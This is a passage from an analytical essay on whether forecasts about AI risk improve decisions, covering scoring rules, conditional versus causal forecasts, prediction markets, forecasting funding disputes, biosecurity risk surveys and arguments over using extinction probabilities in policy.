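If the event doesn't happen, a perfect forecast would have saved everyone the cost of protection. Users with thresholds below $p$ wasted $t$, and the others have no regret. The average is

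$$\int_0^p t\,dt = \frac{p^2}{2}$$

In both cases the average regret is half the squared error, so the Brier score is twice the average regret. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) trace this result to the 1960s in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They omit the factor of two when they state the result, but include it in the last line of their proof.

The result gives skill scores a practical meaning. Gita, who answered 100 questions about AI, had a skill score of 31%. If users with evenly spread thresholds relied on her forecasts, they would together save 31% of what perfect forecasts would save them.

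But many thresholds for rare disasters are around 1% or lower, rather than spread evenly from 0 to 1, and users with such low thresholds hardly affect the Brier score. Iris correctly gives 3% to each of many rare events, while Jonas gives them 0.38%. Their forecasts lead to different decisions only for users with thresholds between those two figures. These users would make up 2.6% of the total if thresholds were spread evenly, which is why Jonas's average Brier score is only 0.0007 worse. Yet a user who can spend 1 to prevent a loss of 100 spends 1 each time if she trusts Iris, and loses an average of 3 if she trusts Jonas.

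The logarithmic score gives more weight than the Brier score to users with extreme thresholds. Flores and colleagues show that it also measures average regret, but with users' thresholds spread evenly over the logarithm of the odds. It therefore gives thresholds from 0.1% to 1% about as much weight as those from 1% to 10%, whereas the Brier score gives them a tenth as much. This is another reason to prefer the logarithmic score for forecasts of catastrophe.

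### A worse score can be worth more

A forecast can be accurate without being useful. People often assume that accurate forecasts must be useful and so neglect their value, as McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extreme Weather Bench*. To illustrate the difference, suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 AI products, which fall into four groups.

| Products | Chance of a serious accident | Kira's forecast | Leo's forecast |
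|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0% | 0.75% | 0% |
| 400 | 1.5% | 0.75% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 | 70% | 70% | 50% |

Both forecasters are well calibrated. Kira is good at telling dangerous products from very dangerous ones, while Leo is good at telling safe products from slightly risky ones. Kira has the better expected Brier score, 0.048 compared with Leo's 0.056.

Suppose an accident costs 100 and an inspection that prevents it costs 1, so the threshold for inspecting is 1%. A regulator that follows Kira's forecasts inspects only the 200 most dangerous products, which costs 200, and should expect six accidents among the rest, which cost another 600, for a total of 800. A regulator that follows Leo's forecasts also inspects the 400 slightly risky products, pays 600 in total and should expect no accidents. Inspecting everything would cost 1,000, and a regulator with perfect forecasts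 would pay 106, so the most that forecasts could save is 894. Leo's forecasts save 400 of that, a relative value of 45%, and Kira's save 200, a relative value of 22%. If inspections cost 40 instead of 1, Kira's forecasts would be more valuable than Leo's.

Flores and colleagues found the same reversal in a real medical problem. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but authorities have suggested risk thresholds ranging from 1.66% to 3%. The researchers trained one model to do well at a threshold of 2%. Its Brier score was worse than the standard version's, at 0.0415 against 0.0263, but its average regret was about 18% lower within the range of thresholds that doctors might use.

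One proposal is to score forecasts only over the thresholds that matter to the decision-maker. For a range of 1% to 5%, for example, the scorer treats any forecast below 1% as 1% and any above 5% as 5%, then calculates the Brier score and subtracts the best score possible after those changes. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by lying, but someone who believes 0.38% gets the same score by reporting 0.9%. This doesn't harm users whose thresholds fall in the range, because neither figure would lead them to act.

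A forecast with a poor Brier score can still be very valuable to someone who would act on a very low probability. In Richardson's example, heavy rain fell on about 2% of occasions. The forecasts had a Brier skill of only 6%, but they gave some users with low thresholds for acting about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts.

Some decision-makers must choose how to divide a limited resource, not just whether to protect. In an epidemic, for example, a government may have to divide a fixed supply of equipment among several regions. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) scores forecasts by how well they guide that choice. The scorer works out how someone who trusted the forecast would divide the supply, then calculates the harm that would follow given the actual number of patients. Scores of this kind are always proper. If the size of the supply is unknown,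 the scorer can average over several possible sizes. A similar score could test how well forecasts help a regulator divide 20 inspectors among AI companies.

Other fields also measure value directly. Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron (2022), in *Forecasting Electricity Prices*, report that researchers increasingly compare the profits different forecasts would have earned, since smaller errors don't always mean higher profits. Most research on AI forecasters does not yet measure value this way. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), which combines AI systems' forecasts with forecasts from other sources, warns that its improvements are in accuracy, "not downstream decision quality".

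### What difference would a policy make?

A government deciding whether to adopt an AI policy needs at least two forecasts, one of the risk with the policy and one of the risk without it. From these it can calculate $r$, the share of the risk that the policy removes. Conditional forecasts seem to provide both. For example, a panel could estimate the chance of catastrophe if governments pause AI development and the chance if they don't.

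A pause may be a sign of danger as well as a protection against it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be dangerous, and that governments will probably notice and pause if it does. Suppose also that a pause halves the risk in either case. The table shows what happens in 10,000 possible futures.

| | AI is dangerous | AI is less dangerous | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 80 catastrophes in 1,600 futures (5%) | 4 in 800 (0.5%) | 84 in 2,400 (3.5%) |
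| No pause | 40 in 400 (10%) | 72 in 7,200 (1%) | 112 in 7,600 (1.5%) |

Always pausing would lead to 140 catastrophes in the 10,000 futures, and never pausing would lead to 280. But an accurate forecaster would give a 3.5% chance of catastrophe if there is a pause and 1.5% if there isn't, so a reader might wrongly conclude that pausing more than doubles the risk.

Statisticians distinguish the conditional probability $P(Y \mid X)$, the chance of $Y$ if we *observe* $X$, from the causal probability $P(Y \mid \text{do}(X))$, the chance of $Y$ if we *make* $X$ happen. The blogger Dynomight illustrates the difference with vitamin D in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of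 death only a little, if at all.

LEAP's forecasts put the chance of catastrophe at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, but slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily remove 8 percentage points of risk. Some experts may have expected rapid progress to come with fierce competition or weak regulation, which could remain dangerous even if a government slowed progress. Deliberately slowing AI down could also have side effects that naturally slow progress wouldn't.

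### Can markets answer causal questions?

Dynomight criticises *futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies using conditional prediction markets. Traders bet on what will happen if a policy is adopted, and get their money back if it isn't. These refunds can distort prices. Suppose coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Contracts on each coin pay $1 for heads, but the organisers will flip only the coin with the higher price and refund bets on the other.

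A decision-maker who wants heads, and who flips whichever of two coins has the higher market price and refunds bets on the other, may flip the wrong coin. Suppose coin A is more likely to land heads, while coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails. Traders should still pay more for coin B if they expect to learn its type before the market closes, because they will win if it always lands heads and get their money back if its price collapses on news that it always lands tails. Someone has since tried this with real traders, who bid coin B far above coin A even though everyone knew A was more likely to land heads. A market on a risky AI policy could go wrong in the same way, because traders would expect the government to drop the policy if bad news arrived.

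In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are biased but thinks the problem is avoidable. It arises only when new information comes out after traders set the price but before the decision. He would let people with inside information trade, announce decisions just before making them, and add "wait" as an option. He notes that prices are unbiased if the decision is random.

Hanson's remedies could work well for a company board that meets on a fixed date. They are harder to apply to AI policy, where a government may act suddenly after an incident and rely on secret intelligence. Random decisions are more practical for small measures than for large ones. A regulator could choose at random which companies to inspect, but no government would decide at random whether to pause AI. Dynomight thinks conditional markets are still worth running, as long as people treat them like observational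 statistics.

### How well do people and AI systems make conditional forecasts?

There is little evidence on how well people make conditional forecasts. Causal ones are especially hard to score because nobody sees what would have happened under the other policy. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a programme on the related skill of judging how history would have gone if someone had acted differently. It found no earlier systematic research on improving this skill. Because nobody can rerun history, it tested hundreds of people on complex simulations.

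Alexander reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had found, about a year earlier, that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse at such questions than the best superforecasters, but would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute was working on a new test that would take a few more months.

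AI systems have the advantage of being able to answer a huge number of questions cheaply. In the pause example, a forecaster who estimates the risk separately for dangerous and less dangerous AI will find that a pause halves the risk in both cases. Real policies involve many background factors like how dangerous AI is. Ten factors with two possibilities each give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a panel of people but not for an AI system. Alexander says that at least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method can't correct for a factor that nobody thought to include.

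Simulations allow a proper test of causal forecasts. Lee and colleagues use *Freeciv*, a free strategy game similar to *Civilization*. They save a game, change one thing in a copy and continue playing the copy. This gives them the true outcome of the change, which they can use to score forecasts. They also plan to measure ordinary conditional probabilities by counting how often events occur together across many games. Researchers could then test whether a forecaster can tell $P(Y \mid X)$ from $P(Y \mid \text{do}(X))$.

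Early results are mixed. Lee and colleagues ran trials in a computer game, switching a civilisation's government to a republic in one and giving it 500 gold in another. Nine AI models were told about each change, and on average every model's forecasts were closer to the truth than if it had ignored the change. But when another model, Claude Opus 4.5, forecast the effects of the switch to a republic, its Brier score was 0.360, worse than its 0.169 on ordinary questions and the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% to everything. Lee and colleagues describe these trials as demonstrations. Even good results would leave some doubt about whether models can forecast the effects of real policies, since the game has fixed rules and its computer-controlled players don't adapt as people do.

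### Losses without a price

The cost-loss model requires a number for $L$, and people disagree about how bad extinction would be. Treating the loss as infinite doesn't help, because the threshold is then zero and any risk seems to justify any cost.

Richardson describes a way to set a threshold without pricing the loss. The user compares paying for protection with going unprotected and risking the worst outcome. She then says how likely that outcome would have to be for her to have no preference, and that probability is her threshold. Cautious people will give a lower figure than $C/L$, just as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. But when the probabilities are tiny, a politician's answer may depend on whether she gives it in percentages or odds, as college graduates' estimates of extinction risk did.

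### One decision or many?

A fruit grower makes the same choice on hundreds of nights, so her good and bad luck tend to even out, but even she may not get the full value of her forecasts. *What is the true value of forecasts?* models users who learn from experience how far to trust a forecast, and finds that they gain less than the cost-loss model predicts. A government facing a risk of human extinction can't learn this way, because it couldn't use the lesson afterward.

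The model also assumes that the choice is now or never, although the ability to reverse a decision can matter as much as the probability of catastrophe. Take the government that faces a loss of 50 and thinks the experts are twice as likely to be right as the superforecasters. Its estimate of 2.1% is just above its threshold, so under the model it should pay 1 for protection now. But if it could wait until it knew who was right, its expected expense would be 0.73. Waiting is better as long as the catastrophe doesn't happen first and protection is still possible later. Neither condition is guaranteed if a company is about to publish a powerful AI model for anyone to download, because nobody can take it back.

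Several parties may also face the same risk but stand to lose different amounts. Suppose delaying a release would cost an AI company 1. In a catastrophe, the world would lose 1,000, but the company would lose only 5, because it can't lose more than it owns. The company's threshold for delaying is therefore a 20% chance of catastrophe, while the world's is 0.1%. At either 0.38% or 3%, the company should release the model for its own sake and everyone else should want it to wait, so they would still disagree even if the forecasters settled their dispute.

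### Forecasts that change what happens

Warnings about AI may affect both how people behave and how dangerous AI is, whereas a frost forecast doesn't affect the frost. People also stop listening after too many false alarms, and Roulston and Smith show in *The boy who cried wolf* that the best threshold for issuing a warning is then no longer $C/L$. In their simplest example, all forecast probabilities are equally common, and the share of people who obey warnings equals the threshold for issuing them, so warnings issued at 30% or more would persuade 30% of people. Their formula implies that if $C/L$ is 10%, the authorities should wait until the probability reaches about 59% before issuing a warning. Real people are unlikely to be so sensitive to false alarms, but the example shows that the best threshold can be far above $C/L$.

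A warning can also prevent the disaster it predicts. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 3% if governments do nothing and 1% if they act, and they will act only if a trusted forecaster publishes a figure above 2%. Any figure above 2% lowers the risk to 1%, and any other figure leaves it at 3%, so no figure she publishes can be correct. Publishing 3% would do more good than publishing 1%, but her expected Brier score would be slightly worse than if she had said 1% and governments had acted anyway.

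Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. If a well-known panel predicts rapid AI progress, investors may put more money into AI companies and governments may race to keep up with their rivals, which could speed up progress.

The forecaster can avoid the first trap by publishing two probabilities, 3% if governments do nothing and 1% if they act. Both can be correct whatever governments decide, and governments can see from the difference how much acting would reduce the risk. But only one can ever be scored, and both have to be causal forecasts, the kind for which forecasters have the least evidence of skill.

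## Have forecasts about AI improved any decisions?

There is much less evidence about whether AI forecasts improve decisions than about whether they are accurate. Anyone can compare a forecast of a benchmark score with the result, but companies and governments make most of their decisions about AI in private and rarely record what they would have done without a forecast.

People often conflate four claims about a forecast's value: that someone cited it, that a decision-maker read it, that it changed her decision, and that the new decision was better. Suppose a civil servant quotes a LEAP forecast in a report on AI. The minister may never open the report, or she may read it and go ahead with what she had already planned. If she changes her plan, the new one may be worse, perhaps because the forecast was wrong or because she mistook a conditional probability for a causal claim. The forecast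 has value in Murphy's sense only if it leads her to a better decision, which is the hardest of the four claims to document.

### The dispute over funding

In 2026 a former number one forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market that runs mostly on play money, published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. He estimated that donors linked to effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, but he could not find a decision that it had demonstrably improved. He contrasted this with the about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity, and with AI laws that had passed or almost passed. He accepted that the early grants could have been justified as part of a strategy of making many speculative grants in the hope that a few succeed hugely, but thought donors should stop once no big success had appeared. He suspected they carried on because forecasting is fun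 and has become part of their culture.

His total is rough. He added up grants from a funder's spreadsheets, and a member of the Swift Centre, which makes forecasts for paying clients, pointed out that the centre had never received the millions he attributed to it. He agreed to correct the post. Another commenter put forecasting's share of the money for AI and other long-term causes at perhaps $10 million a year, and only if projects such as METR and *AI 2027* are counted.

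Josh Rosenberg, who co-founded and runs the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that the institute had advised senior US national security officials and informed AI companies' decisions about their scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company needs before it develops or releases more capable models. He said he could not publish most of the details. As public evidence, he offered citations in the *International AI Safety Report* and other reports for policymakers, and a grant programme for better AI benchmarks that the XPT had partly inspired.

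The citations show that people who write for policymakers find the forecasts worth quoting. The claim about scaling policies would be much stronger evidence of value, but outsiders can't check it. The institute has shown its confidential case studies mainly to its funders and asked them to judge the results. The funders know more than the public, but they chose to pay for the work and may prefer to think it succeeded.

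Even proof that the institute had changed a company's policy would not show that the policy improved. One critic argued that superforecasters badly underestimate the risk of extinction from AI, so their advice may have made the policies worse. The institute replied that its work with companies was mostly about biological and cybersecurity risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. That makes the objection less relevant, although both groups could still be wrong about those risks.

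Rosenberg declared his interest and wrote that his field's impact "has been far from the dream I've long had for it." Typical experts and superforecasters had underwhelmed him on AI benchmarks, and he thought it would be much more helpful to identify which experts people should trust. He also wrote that researchers still struggled to fit conditional forecasts to decision-makers' needs, and that forecasts work best alongside detailed reports explaining the arguments, which often don't exist. He thought it fairer to compare the institute with think tanks and organisations that publish data than with charities that distribute malaria nets, because the benefits of research are spread thinly and hard to count. He admitted that most attempts to evaluate think tanks had disappointed him too.

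That comparison is a reasonable argument for a lower standard of proof, but it doesn't show that forecasts have improved any decisions. Payments from clients are somewhat better evidence. The Swift Centre earns most of its income from organisations that want forecasts for their own decisions, and its representative said it was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. Clients presumably expect to gain something, though they may be paying for reassurance or for a respectable number to quote. But a grant investigator at the charity Founders Pledge, himself a superforecaster, argued that good forecasters would earn much more if precise forecasts were so useful. He knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a 63% forecast and a 65% one.

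The same investigator had recently looked into a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank. Almost everyone he interviewed thought the main benefit came from producing the forecasts, which makes analysts ask useful questions and bring their disagreements into the open. If they are right, a team could make better decisions even if nobody used its final probabilities, and a Brier score would not measure most of the value.

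A simple formula shows how uncertain the benefits are. Suppose organisations spend $S$ a year, forecasts inform a share $a$ of that spending, and the forecasts make the money they inform go further by a share $g$. The yearly gain is

$$S \times a \times g$$

A researcher who took part in the dispute was confident that the organisations interested in forecasts spend more than $100 billion a year between them, though she expected most of them to do nothing substantive with forecasts. If forecasts informed 1% of that spending and made it 1% more valuable, the gain would be $10 million a year, enough to repay $100 million in a decade. If both figures were 0.1%, the gain would be $100,000 a year, and repayment would take a thousand years. The post's author distrusted this kind of reasoning because people are bad at guessing small percentages. The researcher replied that the share of spending informed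 by forecasts needn't be a guess, since an organisation could track which of its spending decisions used them.

### A grant programme for better benchmarks

The most specific public example of forecasts influencing a decision is the benchmark grant programme run by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). According to Rosenberg, the XPT's participants predicted that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks. The tournament's results also suggested that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's impact. The institute later heard that these findings had contributed to the programme's launch, and the funder cites the XPT in its public description of the programme.

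Here the forecasts seem to have helped change a decision, even though they were too low. More accurate forecasts would only have strengthened the case for new benchmarks, so the error probably did no harm. It is still unclear how much the XPT contributed, and whether the new benchmarks helped anyone make a better decision about AI.

In February 2026 the same funder, Coefficient Giving, announced in an update to its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It expected to support fewer projects than it had planned when it set aside $8–10 million for the call. Coefficient Giving lists the fund as inactive from 30 March but says it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. The post's author welcomed the closure, but the funder's notices give no reason for it, so the closure is weak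 evidence that the earlier grants had failed.

The call for proposals also explained what would make a forecast relevant to a decision. Most people have no clear reason to act differently when they learn that a candidate's chance of winning an election has risen from 45% to 60%, even if the election is important. A forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax is more useful because a government could adopt that tax.

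### A forecast built for a decision

The best public example of such a forecast about AI concerns biological weapons. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. It also asked how that chance would change if AI gained particular abilities and if governments and companies adopted particular safeguards. The table shows the median expert's answers, from *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

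| Situation | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards in the last row, AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The law would also require companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers and orders. In the influenza scenario, these measures together would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the risk.

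A government could use these figures in a cost-loss calculation. A fall of 0.85 percentage points in the chance of at least 100,000 deaths prevents at least 850 deaths a year on average. If the government thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will give non-experts this ability, the safeguards prevent at least 85 expected deaths a year. If it is willing to spend $5 million to prevent one death, it should be willing to spend at least $425 million a year on the safeguards. The calculation depends on the experts being right about how much the safeguards would reduce the risk, and it doesn't show which safeguard to choose if the government can fund only one.

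The experts' forecasts of AI progress were badly wrong. Most thought that AI would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030, but the institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The 0.3% figure depended on this being unlikely. Anyone who held both median views, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passed the test in time, must have given AI at most a 20% chance of passing it, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

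The conditional forecasts could be valuable even though the forecasts of progress were poor. The test result came far earlier than the experts expected, so a government that planned around the forecast date might have put off safeguards for five years. With the conditional forecasts, it would have had a plan ready when the result came in. But the conditional forecasts are valuable only if the test is a good sign of danger, and a later experiment cast doubt on that.

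### Did AI help novices in the laboratory?

Active Site, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. A randomly chosen group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, some of them with biological safeguards removed. The rest had only the internet. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how well 77 forecasters predicted the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

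| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time forecasters had greatly overestimated AI. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, although the groups were small and the differences could be due to chance. After seeing the results, 65 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of an epidemic, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

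The second survey's 0.2% is not a revision of the first study's 1.5%, because the survey had different participants and also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage without killing 100,000 people. If the two groups of novices in the laboratory experiment were about equal in size, five people succeeded without AI and four with it, so the experiment could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It is also weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

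The follow-up may still be more useful to a regulator than the original study, because it ties the risk to a repeatable experiment. Forecasters estimated the risk again, supposing that a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and their median rose to 0.7%. A government could decide now which safeguards it would require after such a result, then fund a new trial every year. Forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial, so a 25% success rate in either would be a clear warning.

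There is little public evidence that anyone has used either study in this way. Rosenberg believes that the institute's work on biological risk has affected important decisions, but neither he nor the published accounts name a safeguard that anyone adopted because of the studies. Researchers have used the institute's help, though. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, thanks the institute for helping to run a forecasting survey.

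### Rules that ask for forecasts

A rule can bring forecasts into a decision even when the decision-makers have no particular interest in them. The European Union did this in July 2025 with a code that helps AI developers show that they comply with its AI Act. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) have to sort serious risks into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists forecasting methods among the things a developer's safety framework should cover.

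These estimates matter because safeguards take time to build. If a company needs a year to secure its computers against theft by a foreign government, it has to start a year before it trains a model worth stealing. Under the code's commitments, developers must also estimate each serious risk, decide whether it is acceptable, and use that judgment to decide whether to go ahead with the model (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial copy of the full text).

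Companies may have reason to skew these forecasts. An early date could attract regulators' attention, while a late one could justify delaying expensive security. Outsiders may find this hard to detect, because developers have to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only when necessary. The EU's AI Office is better placed to detect it, because it could keep every dated estimate and compare it with the reports that developers must submit before they release a model. After a few years it would know which companies had forecast their own progress accurately and whether they had safeguards ready in time.

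### A US government forecasting programme

American policymakers had access to a public forecasting programme for several years. It began as Foretell at Georgetown University, became INFER at the University of Maryland, and moved in 2024 to RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. RAND (2025) still aimed to make it the world's leading source of crowd forecasts on policy questions. The programme has since ended, and RAND's archive of its work includes 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people and 298 scored questions.

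Some of the questions concerned AI. In a review of the programme's uses, RAND (2024) describes a team that studied whether China could build its own versions of the advanced chipmaking machines that US export controls stop it from buying. The team compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's analysts, and one researcher said the results "will help inform proposed policy actions". A US government client also received forecasts about China's AI technology. The review reports that a selected group of 50 forecasters consistently beat the wider crowd, which is evidence of quality, but it doesn't describe any decision that a forecast changed. RAND wrote the review only three months after relaunching the programme, so few decisions could have followed by then.

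Cultivate Labs built and ran the platform, and its founder's companies have worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks since 2006. The founder says clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because leaders ignored the results, and never because the forecasts were too inaccurate. To act on an accurate forecast, some leaders would have had to admit a mistake or give up some of their authority.

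Someone who sells forecasting software has an obvious reason to blame the customers. Leaders can also have good reasons to ignore an accurate forecast, such as when it concerns something they can't change. But if the account is even partly right, donors who pay for greater accuracy are working on the wrong problem. The founder now puts forecasts inside broader descriptions of a few possible futures, because senior people find those easier to use than a single percentage. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) similarly recommends that intelligence analysts use forecasting to support established methods such as scenario planning, rather than replace them.

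### Influence without a known benefit

Some AI forecasts have clearly influenced people, but nobody knows whether the influence was good. The most famous is *AI 2027*, which Rosenberg notes is the basis of popular YouTube videos. A forecaster who commented on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* thought that the US vice president had read *AI 2027*. This is hearsay, and even if it were confirmed, it would not show what the vice president did differently as a result.

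AI progress has stayed fairly close to the schedule in *AI 2027*, which makes it more likely that readers who acted on the scenario were preparing for roughly the right future. But they could still have drawn opposite conclusions from it, since an official might finish it determined to slow AI down or to build it before China does. Whether the scenario improved policy depends on how many readers reacted each way and which reaction was wiser, and we can't infer either from the scenario's accuracy.

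Forecasts of when AI will become very powerful also affect careers. The organisation 80,000 Hours takes them into account when it advises people on how to do the most good. A student who expects such AI in 2028 may leave a doctorate to work on safety immediately, while one who expects it in 2045 may do more good by finishing. Thousands of choices like these could add up to a lot of good or a lot of harm. To find out which, someone would have to follow the people who changed their plans and compare them with similar people who didn't.

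People disagree about the benefits even of forecasts that had a more direct effect on spending. One commenter on the funding post thought research into the difficulty of growing meat from cells had plausibly improved how donors spent millions of dollars on animal welfare. Another wasn't sure the research had moved their spending in the right direction.

### How could someone measure value?

The researcher who discussed the $100 billion in spending helps with a platform that collects forecasts of social science results. She knew of no randomised trial testing whether forecasts improve decisions, but was planning one. A trial should start with a kind of decision an organisation makes often, such as which research grants to fund or which AI products to inspect.

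Before seeing a forecast, each official would write down her choice, her reasons and the probability at which she would choose differently. The organisers would then provide forecasts for a random half of the decisions. For the other half, officials would receive the same background facts without probabilities, because people may change their minds just from taking a second look. Everyone would then make a final choice. If officials changed their choices more often when they had forecasts, the forecasts must have influenced them. The thresholds would show whether officials changed their choices when the forecast crossed their threshold, or only when it suited them.

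To find out whether the decisions improved, reviewers would later add up the costs of each choice, without knowing which officials had seen forecasts. Suppose officials pick the more expensive option 30% of the time without forecasts and 20% of the time with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each half of the trial needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.8)}{(0.3-0.2)^2} \approx 290$$

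decisions. A large funder might make 580 comparable decisions in a few years. It would need more if colleagues discussed their cases, because the organisers would then have to assign forecasts to whole teams to keep the two halves separate.

A government will make far fewer than 580 decisions about whether to pause AI, so evaluating forecasts' effect on large decisions requires a different method. An AI company revising its scaling policy could save its draft, commission forecasts, and record each later change and the reason for it. An independent reviewer could then check whether the forecasts prompted the changes and whether they made sense given what the company knew at the time. Judging the company by what happened next would be unfair, since a sensible precaution usually looks unnecessary when no disaster follows. The reviewer could also measure more immediate results, such as how much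 a new safeguard cost and how often testers got past it.

Such a review could keep the evidence confidential. Companies already show confidential accounts to auditors, and they could show a reviewer their drafts on the same terms. Rosenberg's claims about scaling policies would be much easier to believe if a reviewer chosen by neither the institute nor its funders could read the evidence and publish only a verdict.

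## Which kind of goodness does AI policy need?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not base policy on forecasts of human extinction from AI. They made the case in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They object to governments using the forecasts to justify limits on what people can do, such as stopping developers from releasing models that anyone can download. They don't object to the forecasts as academic research, and they accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find them helpful.

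### The case against extinction forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. She can count how often the event happened in similar past cases (a "reference class"), as a car insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. She can derive the probability from a theory they both accept. Or she can ask the sceptic to trust her judgment.

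Nothing like extinction from AI has happened before, so there is no obvious reference class. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

There is no accepted theory of AI risk. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests suggest how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin farming worldwide. But the risk from AI depends on technological progress and politics, which follow no comparable laws.

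That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%, while the middle half of the superforecasters gave estimates from almost zero to 1%. Their written reasons contained speculation but no quantitative models. A good record on other subjects isn't enough to make a forecast credible. Someone who had predicted many elections correctly would still need evidence to be believed if she said that aliens would land within a year.

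Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's record can't show whether they exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never answers below 1%. They estimate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion questions for Brier scores to show which forecaster is better.

That estimate is much too high for a well-designed test, because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores differ only on events rarer than the floor of $\epsilon = 0.01$. On those questions the better forecaster's average lead is $\epsilon^2/3$, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\epsilon^3/3}$. The number of rare questions that gives her a 95% chance of being ahead is roughly

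$$N = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{\epsilon^3/3}}{\epsilon^2/3}\right)^2 \approx \frac{8.1}{\epsilon} = 810$$

Only one question in 100 is that rare, so a general test would need about 81,000 questions. The conclusion still holds for AI extinction, since nobody has 810 questions that resemble it.

The rest of their argument is about legitimacy. A government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, and if it relies on a forecast, those reasons have to come from the forecaster. Even an accurate forecast would not meet this requirement if nobody could explain it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay published by the Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say the state should not restrict freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't see how a cost-benefit calculation could quantify the harm of violating that principle.

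### Can governments do without a number?

One reply is that a government that does nothing is also gambling. If a measure is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 2%, rejecting it is a mistake unless the risk is lower. A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology argued that any choice of priorities reflects a view about what is likely, even if the person choosing insists she is uncertain. Another reader used the alien example to argue the opposite point. If we learned that aliens would arrive in 20 years, it would be foolish not to prepare, even though we would have neither a reference class nor a theory.

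This reply shows that governments can't avoid judging the risk, but not that a survey's median is a good judgment. A jury can acquit someone without thinking he is innocent, because the prosecution has to prove its case. Narayanan and Kapoor want a similar rule for AI, under which people who call for restrictions have to justify their estimates, so they decline to discuss why the estimates might be too low. But a burden of proof makes sense only if society can tolerate the mistakes it allows, and people who fear extinction think society could not survive wrongly leaving AI unrestricted. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, and that forecast has no reference class either.

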